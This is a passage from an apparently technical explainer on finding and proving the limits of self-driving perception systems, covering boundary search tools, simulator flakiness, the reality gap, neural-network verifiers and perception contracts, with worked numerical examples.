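One score measures how close the pair is to the boundary. The margin of a drive is half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. In a 4-metre lane, a car that strays 1.5 metres has a margin of 0.5, and one that strays 2.3 metres has a margin of −0.3. DeepJanus multiplies the margins of the two drives. A negative product means that the car stayed in its lane on one road and left it on the other, so the pair straddles the boundary and gets the best score, −1. Otherwise, the score is the product, and lower is better. Margins of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.10, while 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.03. Two failing drives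 also have a positive product, so favouring lower scores moves the search back towards the boundary if it goes too far past it.

The other score rewards variety:

score = distance to the nearest saved pair − k × distance between the two roads.

The distances measure how much editing it takes to turn one road into another. For roads, Riccio and Tonella set k to 0.01. If a pair is 50 units from the nearest saved pair and its two roads are 4 units apart, the score is 50 − 0.04 = 49.96, so nearly all of it comes from variety. The similarity of the two roads matters more in choosing which pairs to save. DeepJanus saves any new boundary pair that is more than 35 units from every saved pair. Otherwise, it compares the new pair with the nearest saved pair and keeps the one whose roads are more alike.

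To choose the next generation, DeepJanus favours pairs that no other pair beats on both scores. It also replaces up to two of the weakest pairs with new ones, preferably made from starting roads that have not yet led to a boundary pair. This helps the search not get stuck on one type of bend.

Riccio and Tonella compared two versions of the steering network, one trained on a single wavy road and the other on a set that also included 30 varied roads. They checked the failing road in each boundary pair against American highway guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. Only one of the better-trained network's 142 failing roads met the guideline, by less than half a foot, compared with 56 of the other network's 229. On a clear day with no other traffic, the only conditions tested, the better-trained network's boundary therefore lay almost entirely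 among roads with curves too sharp for the guidelines.

Riccio and Tonella also measured how far the boundary lay from a straight road, but this was less informative. The failing roads were on average 57.2 units away for the better network and 55.6 for the other. They call the better network's boundary significantly larger, but the difference for the failing roads could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The difference was clearer for the passing roads, which averaged 56.0 units for the better network and 52.9 for the other.

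### Filling a grid with the worst case in each cell

Engineers cannot see directly from a set of boundary pairs which kinds of road cause trouble. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by sorting roads into a grid whose axes are features people can understand, such as the number of turns and the radius of the sharpest one. Each cell keeps only the road with the lowest margin. The search picks a filled cell at random, alters its road, simulates the drive and finds the cell where the new road belongs. If that cell holds a road with a margin of 0.4 metres and the new road has a margin of −0.1, the new road replaces the old one and the cell now contains a failure.

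In ten-hour runs, DeepHyperion found an average of 140 to 213 failing roads, depending on the axes, while DeepJanus found 5. DeepHyperion's failures occupied between about 11 and 53 cells. With the axes that gave 53, DeepJanus's failures occupied about 5.

These counts favour DeepHyperion because it collects single failures, while DeepJanus searches for pairs and discards any that resemble a pair it has already saved. The axes that gave 53 cells also describe the car's driving rather than the road. One axis is the car's average distance from the lane centre, and a car that drives far from the centre is already close to leaving the lane. Engineers can still use DeepHyperion's grid to find which features accompany failures, and DeepJanus's pairs to locate the boundary among roads with those features.

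### Searching inside an image generator

Control points describe the shape of a road, but not details such as the light on wet asphalt or a pedestrian's coat. Newer tools vary these details with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Similar codes usually give similar pictures, so a search can change the code instead of the pixels.

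In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) blend the code of an image from one class, such as a handwritten 5, with a code from another class. They use bisection to search for the smallest share of the second code that changes the classifier's answer. As with fog, bisection could miss a smaller share that also changes the answer.

Many of the resulting pictures did not look like the class they were supposed to show. To make them more realistic, Merabishvili and colleagues moved each code towards the average code:

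new code = average + ψ × (old code − average).

If one number in the code is 7 and its average is 2, ψ = 0.6 changes it to 5. For digits, people accepted 11 of 25 pictures without this step and 20 of 25 with ψ = 0.6, but the accepted pictures were about a fifth less varied. For small colour photographs, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17 of 25. The samples are small, and none of the pictures shows a driving scene.

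Blending whole codes changes many features at once, so it does not reveal which one caused the switch. The tool in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) changes one feature at a time. For a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses, adding glasses should change the answer, but altering the eyebrows should not. A vision-language model classifies the altered feature as relevant or irrelevant. If the feature is relevant, the search keeps adjusting it until it reaches the decision boundary. If an irrelevant feature strongly affects the classifier's output, the classifier has learned a false cue.

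These methods have two limits for driving. A generator also learns from examples, so one trained on no images of yellow raincoats is unlikely to produce them. The switch these methods find lies on the decision boundary but may not lie on the acceptability boundary.

### Testing where the verdict is least certain

A detailed simulation can take minutes, so engineers often train a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of a drive from its conditions. A useful surrogate also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. In Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, this gives the probability P that a drive will fail, and each possible test gets a score of

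1 − 2|P − 0.5|.

A test with P = 0.5 scores 1, because the surrogate cannot tell whether the car will pass. Tests with P = 0.9 or P = 0.1 score 0.2. Suppose a drive fails if the time to collision ever drops below 0.1 seconds, and the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution:

| Predicted shortest time to collision | Standard deviation | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.37 | 0.74 |
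| 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 s | 1.0 s | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 s | 0.3 s | 0.001 | 0.003 |

A high score can therefore mean either that the test is close to the predicted boundary or that the surrogate's predictions are uncertain in that region. The search runs more tests where scores are high, retrains the surrogate on the results and repeats.

Winkelmann and colleagues tried this on four simulated driving tasks with between 5 and 20 conditions, running ten rounds of 500 or 1,000 tests each. In the parking task, 10,000 evenly spread tests contained only about ten serious crashes, too few for any surrogate to learn from. Choosing tests by score helped more than choosing a better type of surrogate. Three of the four types could pick out 90% of the critical cases with a hit rate at least a hundred times that of random choice, but for the last 10% the hit rate sometimes fell to the random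 level.

The surrogate's assumptions help explain such gaps. A Gaussian process, the most common type for this purpose, normally assumes that results vary about equally smoothly everywhere, so its uncertainty depends mainly on the distance to the nearest tests. Winkelmann and colleagues point out that this assumption is wrong when another car cuts in ahead. The result barely changes when the time gap shrinks from 10 seconds to 8, but it can change greatly from 3 seconds to 1.

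If the true boundary is ragged, the surrogate can make wrong predictions with high confidence. Suppose the car passes easily at 100 and 90 metres of visibility but fails between 96 and 94. A smooth surrogate might give P = 0.01 at 95 metres, which scores 0.02. The search would almost never test there, so it would probably not collect the result that could correct the surrogate. More flexible models can instead treat rare failures as noise, as a neural network did in a lane-keeping task where the controller occasionally became unstable. Engineers should therefore reserve some tests for places where the surrogate predicts that the car will pass.

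### Two simulators and one search

A search can run some tests in a faster, less realistic simulator instead of predicting their results. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree on a test. Tests with a predicted probability of agreement above 0.8 run in the fast simulator, and the rest run in the detailed one.

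They compared this method with three alternatives on two driving systems. The table shows the number of tests before the slash and the number of failures confirmed in the detailed simulator after it, both averaged over six runs.

| Task and time per run | Fast only | Detailed only | With a surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, 3 hours | 663 / 17 | 360 / 76 | 310 / 164 | 410 / 247 |
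| Car cutting in, 2.5 hours | 613 / 0 | 320 / 129 | 825 / 88 | 305 / 177 |
| Lane change, 6 hours | 273 / 6 | 70 / 16 | 267 / 37 | 118 / 44 |

SimFusion found the most failures in every task. But the reported times don't include preparation, which took 7.4 hours for the system in the first two tasks because the classifier needs examples from both simulators. A team that plans a single three-hour search would gain much less than one that reuses the classifier many times.

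The fast simulators can also hide perception errors. The one for the first two tasks gives the planner the true positions of other road users, so it cannot show what happens when lidar misses a pedestrian. The simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of tests for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but these were mostly passes, and only 1.7% of all tests failed in both. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed only in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian task and 16% in the lane-change task.

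It is less clear whether the fast simulators more often missed failures or raised false alarms. Sorokin and colleagues write that misses were more common, but the precision and recall they report imply the opposite. By those figures, the fast simulators caught at most about a quarter of the failures in either system.

### Turning near misses into failures

A simulated drive without a collision may still include a near miss. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) introduces Foresee, which looks for near misses in the recorded positions and speeds of a drive. It checks which road users came close to the car, whether their paths crossed the car's, and whether a slight change in the car's speed or direction would have caused a collision. It then reruns the few seconds around each near miss with small changes, such as replacing a slow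 vehicle with a faster one.

For a driving system called InterFuser, Foresee selected 274 near misses from 103 routes. It simulated four variants of each ten-second clip and found an average of 94 collisions, or about one in every 12 variants. Choosing moments at random found 33, and an existing failure predictor that looks for unusual camera images found 65. An exhaustive search that cut a clip around every second of every drive found 233, but the exhaustive experiments took 43 days of simulation.

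Foresee found about 40% as many collisions as the exhaustive search. That figure may understate its share of the distinct problems, since the exhaustive clips overlap and could contain the same collision more than once. On a second driving system, Foresee found 28 collisions and random selection found 21, so its advantage over random selection depends on the system.

### Invalid inputs

A search for extreme cases can produce inputs that could never occur or that have no right answer. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five generators on three classification tasks, with the help of 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but some of these no longer matched their expected label. If a search bends a handwritten 5 until people read it as a 6, a classifier that answers "6" has made no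 mistake.

An invalid driving test can also fail the car for something it could not prevent. One of Foresee's changes gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle from the full range the simulator accepts. Naziri and Stocco consider the results realistic because they stay within the simulator's limits, but a vehicle that suddenly steers as sharply as it can into the next lane could hit even a well-driven car. Before counting such a collision as a failure, an engineer should check whether an attentive driver could have avoided it.

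### Results that change on a second run

Some simulators give different results when they run the same test twice, a problem called flakiness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names concurrency as one cause that remains even with a fixed random seed, because parts of a program that run at the same time may finish in a different order on each run. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, were potentially flaky. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the figure was 1 to 5%, depending on the definition of failure.

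Flakiness can create false boundary pairs. Suppose the car fails in 30% of runs on each of two nearly identical roads. If an engineer simulates each road once, there is a 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% chance that one passes and the other fails, although the car handles both equally well. In bisection, one wrong result can confine all later tests to the wrong half of the range.

Discarding flaky tests, as was done in the 2022 test-selection experiments, can remove the cases an engineer is looking for, because a small variation is most likely to change the verdict near the boundary. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. This filters out some chance results, but two simulators can share the same error. For a boundary pair, repeating both drives is better. If the car fails in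 1 of 20 runs on one road and in 15 of 20 on the other, the difference between the roads is real.

### Failures that do not carry over to the road

Even a simulator that gives the same result every time can fail to match how a real car behaves. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of this problem. They distinguish false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when a simulated failure does not happen in reality. Only 61 of the studies report more than one kind of measurement, such as image realism and the car's behaviour. More realistic images alone do not establish that a car will pass or fail the same tests on the road as in simulation.

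*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four ways of running matching lane-keeping and obstacle tests with a small model car: simulating everything, feeding simulated sensor data to the real car, adding virtual obstacles to the real car's sensor data, and using only real sensors and obstacles. Differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it steered and accelerated. Of the three methods that used simulation, only adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the real failures.

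The tests took place indoors on tracks a few metres across, so they do not show how large the gap is for a full-sized car in rain. They do suggest that engineers can check a simulation by repeating its boundary pairs on a closed track, with the real cameras and a virtual pedestrian. If the car passes both tests in a pair or fails both, the simulated boundary is in the wrong place.

### Many copies of one failure

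Once a search finds a failure, small changes to that test often produce more failures with the same cause. *SafePlanner* (2026), which tests the planner of Baidu's Apollo driving system, reports 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests. These represented 156 distinct cases and 15 categories of root cause, an average of about 35 failures per category.

How a search chooses its starting points affects how many of them lead to errors. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared tools that repeatedly alter images to make a classifier fail. With the selection rule from one tool, TensorFuzz, only 7% of the starting images led to an error. The rule from another, DeepHunter, raised this to 65%, and a rule that spread the effort more evenly raised it to 78%.

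A method that finds more failures can also spread them less evenly across types. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures in the pedestrian task, SimFusion reached 94% of the groups and the detailed simulator alone reached 60%. But SimFusion's failures were concentrated in fewer of those groups, with an evenness score of 43% compared with 80%. Retraining a model on all 247 failures would mostly teach it about the few most common types.

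### What a list of failures leaves out

The share of failed tests in a search depends partly on how the search selects tests, so it does not measure the car's failure rate. In the pedestrian task, 60% of SimFusion's tests failed, compared with 21% when the search used only the detailed simulator, although the driving system was the same. To get a failure rate, an engineer needs the operational profile, and must then either test inputs in the proportions given by that profile or correct for the search's oversampling of dangerous inputs, as importance sampling does.

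A search that stops finding failures does not prove that none remain. If failures occupy one millionth of the space of possible tests, ten thousand random tests have only about a 1% chance of hitting one. A guided search can do much better if the car's margin shrinks as the tests approach the failures, because it can follow the decline. But when a response is chaotic, the margin can stay large until the response suddenly jumps, which leaves the search no decline to follow. Running more tests lowers the chance of missing such a failure, but only a proof that covers every input in a region can rule out failures there.

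## Proving that a set of inputs produces no unacceptable response

A proof covers every input in a set, including inputs that no search would find, while a test covers only one. A typical claim about a perception model is that the score for "pedestrian" stays above the score for "background" for every image in which each value differs by at most ε from its value in a given photograph. If ε is 1/255, a single proof covers all of the roughly 10 to the power of 3 million variants of a full-HD photograph in which no value changes by more than one level. This kind of claim, known as local robustness, is about whether the model's output is stable under small changes, not whether it is correct.

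A verifier is a program that tries to decide such a claim. It either proves the claim, finds a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the claim) or runs out of time. If it proves the claim for ε = 1/255 and finds a counterexample for ε = 3/255, the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary lies between those sizes. Bisection can then narrow the range. It is reliable here, unlike in the fog example, because each larger set contains all the smaller ones, so the claim can switch from true to false only once as ε grows.

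### Interval bounds

The simplest proofs replace each number in the network with a range and carry the ranges through the layers. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a is between 0.8 and 1.2, so the smallest value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the output is between 0.5 and 1.1. If the output must be above 0.4, this calculation proves that it is for every a and b in those ranges.

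The method takes little computation even for a large network. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), it needs two passes through the network to find the lower and upper bounds, followed by a simple optimisation.

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's output separately, so it ignores how the outputs depend on each other. Suppose two identical neurons both compute ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Each output lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives a difference in [−1, 1], although the true difference is always 0. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the difference stays below 0.5. In a deep network, the bounds can become looser with each layer, so a proof can fail even when the network has no fault.

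### Splitting into cases

A verifier can tighten the bounds by considering cases separately. If x is at least zero, both neurons output x, and if x is negative, both output 0, so the difference is 0 in either case. ReLU is a straight line within each case, so the verifier can subtract formulas instead of ranges, and the terms cancel.

Every neuron whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases to check. Twenty such neurons give about a million cases, and fifty give about 10^15. Modern verifiers use branch and bound to avoid most of these cases. They calculate bounds first, split only where the bounds are too loose, and drop a case as soon as its bounds settle the claim. In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with each such neuron.

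A verifier can run out of time even on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for such classifiers on 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, with changes of up to 2/255 per value and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly. The verifier proved that the correct answer was stable for 66.0% and ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier proved stability for only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%.

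The wider network could still be the more robust one. If all its unanswered cases were stable, its share of stable cases would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network. Those 1,433 unanswered cases took about 17 days of computing. Training a network to withstand larger changes also lowers its accuracy. The narrower design, when the same team trained it to withstand changes of 8/255, classified only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, with proofs of stability for 35.5%.

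### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on individual neurons, so it works for networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and outputs the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the model answers "pedestrian" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed model then gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

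r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

This turns the earlier noise-to-distance formula into a guarantee. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The share of "pedestrian" answers falls most when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. Even then, a movement of length s lowers the share only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which reaches one half when s = r = σΦ⁻¹(p). The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, while the original model may have errors much closer to the image.

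With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If they all change equally, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.58 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0015 in each, or about 0.4 of one grey level. Haze that brightens every value by 0.1 moves the image by 38.8, 67 times the certified radius. To certify that distance with the same p, an engineer would need noise with σ ≈ 17, which would make pedestrians unrecognisable.

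The engineer must also estimate p by sampling. If the model gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If it gives the same answer for all of 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.95, which is about 50% larger but takes 100 times as much computation. For a camera that delivers 10 frames a second, even the smaller sample would require running the model 10,000 times per second.

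For detectors, *LipSSD* (2026) describes a variant called median smoothing, which takes the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies and gives guarantees for both the box's class and its coordinates. If σ is 0.25 and the image changes by at most 0.25, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original results. For example, if those percentiles for a box's left edge are 410 and 418 pixels, no change of that size can move the median edge outside that range. *LipSSD* also notes that methods of this kind are hard to use where detection must be fast.

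### What verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition gives every tool the same networks, claims and time limits. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong verdict. In 2026, 13 tools entered, and α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked it first of seven tools the year before.

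The overall share says little about driving, because many of the networks have only a handful of inputs. These are α,β-CROWN's results in 2026 on five tasks that use images:

| Task | Network and image size | Allowed change | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | reduced YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | not stated | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 1 to 15 levels per value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
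| Indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters, 32 × 56 | tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Everyday photographs | VGG-16, 138 million parameters, 224 × 224 | from one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs | transformers, about 70,000 parameters, 32 × 32 | 1 level per value | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. The verifier proved or disproved every claim about VGG-16, though some of those claims allowed only one pixel to change. It did so for fewer than two thirds of the claims about transformers with 1/2,000 as many parameters. Transformer layers multiply ranges together, and the results are harder to bound than those of ReLU.

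The traffic sign networks were up to 96% accurate on ordinary German signs, yet the verifier found counterexamples to 36 of 45 claims. These networks round the outputs of many neurons to −1 or 1. When the range of a neuron's input includes zero, its output could be either value, which probably helps explain why no tool proved any of the remaining nine claims.

The indoor benchmark comes closest to a physical change on the road, because it moves the camera instead of altering pixels directly. But its typical movements are 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards and 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A car at 15 m/s travels 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second. Each proof covers a stretch of 0.02 millimetres, so covering one metre in a single scene would take 50,000 proofs. The benchmark also lets each pixel vary independently within the range it takes over the movement, so the set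 includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce.

### Proofs about detected objects

A detector can output many boxes, so the claim to be proved must be defined more carefully than for a classifier. In the competition, the YOLO network divides an image into 13 by 13 cells and outputs five boxes for each, 845 in total. The claim is that after any allowed perturbation, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. This does not rule out false alarms. The verifier proved the claim in 66 of 72 cases (92%).

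This result is hard to relate to a car's detector. Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the perturbations were. Their summary of the network's size is also unreliable, since it lists at most 308 input values and a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112. The small image is also a severe limit. Shrinking a full-HD image to a width of 52 pixels would reduce a pedestrian 40 pixels wide to about one pixel.

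Other proofs concern the position of the box. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) calculate bounds on IoU, the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes. Their method did better than a more basic interval method in tests on runways seen from a landing aircraft and on handwritten digits.

Basic interval arithmetic can fail to prove that a predicted box is acceptable even when it always is. Suppose the labelled box runs from 0 to 40 pixels horizontally, and both boxes are 100 pixels tall. Under perturbation, the predicted left edge can lie anywhere from 0 to 12 and the right edge from 40 to 52. The shared area is then between 2,800 and 4,000 pixels, and the predicted box's own area is between 2,800 and 5,200. The combined area is the sum of both boxes minus the shared part, so treating these ranges separately gives a maximum of 4,000 + 5,200 −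 2,800 = 6,400. The lower bound on IoU is therefore 2,800 / 6,400 = 0.44, below the usual limit of 0.5. But the combined area can't exceed 5,200, which it reaches when the right edge is at 52. The true minimum IoU is 2,800 / 5,200 = 0.54, so the box always passes.

*COMMIT* (2024) applies smoothing to detectors that combine several sensors. It divides the range of a change, such as a rotation, into small intervals, calculates a lower bound on IoU for each, and reports the smallest bound. Such changes are closer to what happens on a road than independent changes to each pixel, but someone still has to choose which ones to consider.

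*LipSSD* concludes that formal verification of detectors does not yet extend to large models and datasets. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), on proofs about an object's position and orientation, finds that existing verification of learned detectors covers only local robustness. So nobody has proved that a full-sized driving detector finds every pedestrian in even one ordinary kind of scene.

### Trusting the verifier

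Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check, and verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong or unsupported verdicts, and nnenum received 58. α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and received none.

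A lack of penalties can also be misleading. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's makers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have avoided penalties. ACT's ten penalties on other benchmarks are a reason to doubt its perfect score.

Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer running it rounds after each step, so a proof with a very small margin might not hold for the running software. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, safety engineers should test the verifier as they would any other software.

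### Describing the inputs

Even a perfect verifier needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and a change like "the road bends to the right" is much harder to describe mathematically than "each value changes by at most one level". One solution is to put an image generator in front of the network. A competition benchmark does this with a generator that draws a vehicle from its distance and four other numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier then has to check ranges of five numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the estimated distance stayed within its limits in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can draw.

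Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, use a second learned network to describe the road instead. They studied an Audi network that does direct perception, which means it computes the next waypoint and heading from a camera image without first listing objects. They wanted to prove claims such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

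Researchers trained a small classifier to recognise right-hand bends from the features in one of a steering network's last layers. A verifier then ignores the earlier layers and checks whether any combination of feature values could make the classifier output "bends right" while the network steers far left. If no such combination exists, no image can produce that pair of outputs.

Allowing every conceivable combination of feature values is too cautious, because most never occur on a road. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest and highest value of each feature on the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and searched for unacceptable responses only within those ranges. The proof is valid only while every feature stays within its range, so the car needs a monitor that warns when one leaves it.

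The separate ranges were often too loose, for the same reason as with the two identical neurons. Cheng and colleagues also recorded the differences between neighbouring features. If two features each range from 0 to 1 in the training data but never differ by more than 0.1, the bounds on their difference shrink from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1], and the verifier can rule out the pair (0, 1).

With these restrictions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, which is a more likely mistake, and they suspected that the network itself was at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the neighbouring lane, the classifier did little better than chance. The last layers had apparently discarded that information because choosing a waypoint did not require it.

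The proof also depends on the classifier being right. If 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 2% of those, the proof leaves out 0.1% of all images. At 10 images a second, that is one image every 100 seconds on average. The network may handle those images well, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, instead builds the guarantee into the training of a network that finds the centre of the lane. An answer counts as correct if it is within a set tolerance of the label, because when people labelled the same 1,280-pixel-wide image twice, their two labels often differed by 10 pixels. If the label is 600 and the tolerance is 10, any answer from 590 to 610 has a loss of zero.

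Cheng then lets every feature in a chosen layer vary by up to κ and calculates interval bounds on the output. Training penalises any part of the bounds outside the tolerance. If the tolerance runs from 590 to 610 pixels, bounds of 588 to 615 overshoot by 2 and 5 pixels. The error is their average, 3.5, which training squares. If training brings the loss to zero, any image whose features are all within κ of a training image's features must get an answer within the tolerance of that training image's label.

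This covers more than small pixel changes, because two very different images can have similar features. But κ doesn't correspond directly to road conditions. To find out whether a wet lens keeps the features within κ, an engineer has to record images through a wet lens and measure their features.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how wrong the perception output may be, without describing the images, and the proof establishes that the vehicle stays safe as long as the error remains within that limit. The car from the braking calculation travels at 15 m/s and needs 18.75 metres to stop. Suppose it starts braking when its perception model reports an obstacle 25 metres away or closer. If the model overestimates the distance by 6.25 metres, the car starts braking with exactly 18.75 metres left. With 10 readings a second, it can travel another 1.5 metres before the next reading,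 so the contract must limit the overestimate to 4.75 metres. Given that limit, simple physics proves that the car stops in time, whatever kind of network produces the reading.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues developed a method for finding such limits automatically. In one example, a simulated car keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that estimates the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre. They compare the network's estimates with the true values and fit a straight-line formula for each region of the road. For a car 0.5 metres from the centre, the formula might predict an estimate of 0.5 metres. They then widen the range around that prediction as far as the steering program can tolerate, perhaps to between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, and a program-analysis tool checks that the car stays safe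 for every estimate in the range.

The proof covers the steering program and the car's movement, and assumes that LaneNet's estimates stay within the range. Hsieh and colleagues do not try to prove this assumption, but measure how often it holds. In some conditions more than 90% of the estimates were within the range, but in others the match was poor, which they attribute to a very strict safety requirement. At 10 images a second, even a 95% match would mean an average of one estimate outside the range every two seconds. Many of those errors would be harmless, because the car can recover from a single bad estimate, but the proof does not apply when they occur.

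Good perception can fail a strict requirement. If the contract requires that a car never move farther from the lane centre, a car 2 centimetres to the right of centre needs a position estimate accurate to within 2 centimetres, or it may steer the wrong way. If the contract requires only that the car stay in its lane, the same car can tolerate much larger errors.

### Conservative perception models

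No detector meets a contract that forbids misses, so another approach is to calculate the probability of a collision from how often the detector misses. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle. Its model is conservative, meaning that the range of probabilities it gives for avoiding a collision should include the real system's probability.

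An engineer first divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and counts the detections in each. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in all of 200 images taken between 20 and 25 metres away. The true detection rate in that bin could still be below 100%. To be 95% confident about ten such bins together, the engineer needs 99.5% confidence in each, which puts the detection rate for this bin between 97.0% and 100%.

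The rate can also vary within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a smooth S-shaped curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin. If the curve falls from 99% at 20 metres to 96% at 25 metres, the interval's lower end drops by another 3 percentage points to 94.0%. A program called a model checker then combines the intervals with the car's braking rules and calculates the lowest and highest chance of stopping safely.

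Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on an artificial detector, and the calculated range contained the measured safety rate for every bin width they tried. Without the extra widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. But the artificial detector's rate followed the same kind of S-shaped curve that the method fits, so this test could not show how the method performs when the curve has the wrong shape. They also tested the detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator and found the results conservative.

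The guarantee requires the fitted curve to change at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this mostly held in their tests and leave a theoretical study to future work. An S-shaped curve only rises or only falls with distance, but confidence in the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues rose, fell and rose again as the car approached. A narrow band of distances with many misses could therefore fail to show up in either the curve or the bin's average.

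The model also randomly samples whether the pedestrian is detected in each frame, with a probability that depends only on the car's current state. It therefore treats misses as independent even when they share a cause, such as a dark coat, and can greatly understate the chance of several misses in a row. Engineers could correct this by adding the pedestrian's clothing to the model's states, but only if they knew that clothing mattered.

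Current verifiers cannot supply the bound that a contract needs, because their proofs cover only tiny changes around single images. The car cannot check the bound directly while driving either, because it doesn't know the true distance. For now the bound has to come from measured errors, which support it only for driving that resembles the data. If all 200 images in the example were from clear days, the interval of 94% to 100% does not apply in fog, even if the proof that uses it is rigorous.

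## Estimating how often driving crosses the boundary

A search or a proof can show that a car fails in certain conditions, but the risk to the public depends on how often the car encounters them. The share of the input space those conditions occupy hardly matters. A model could respond chaotically to static, which fills nearly all of that space, and still be safe, because no working camera produces static. Low sun behind one junction occupies a tiny part of the input space, but a robotaxi fleet may encounter it every clear evening.

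### Weighting failures by the operational profile

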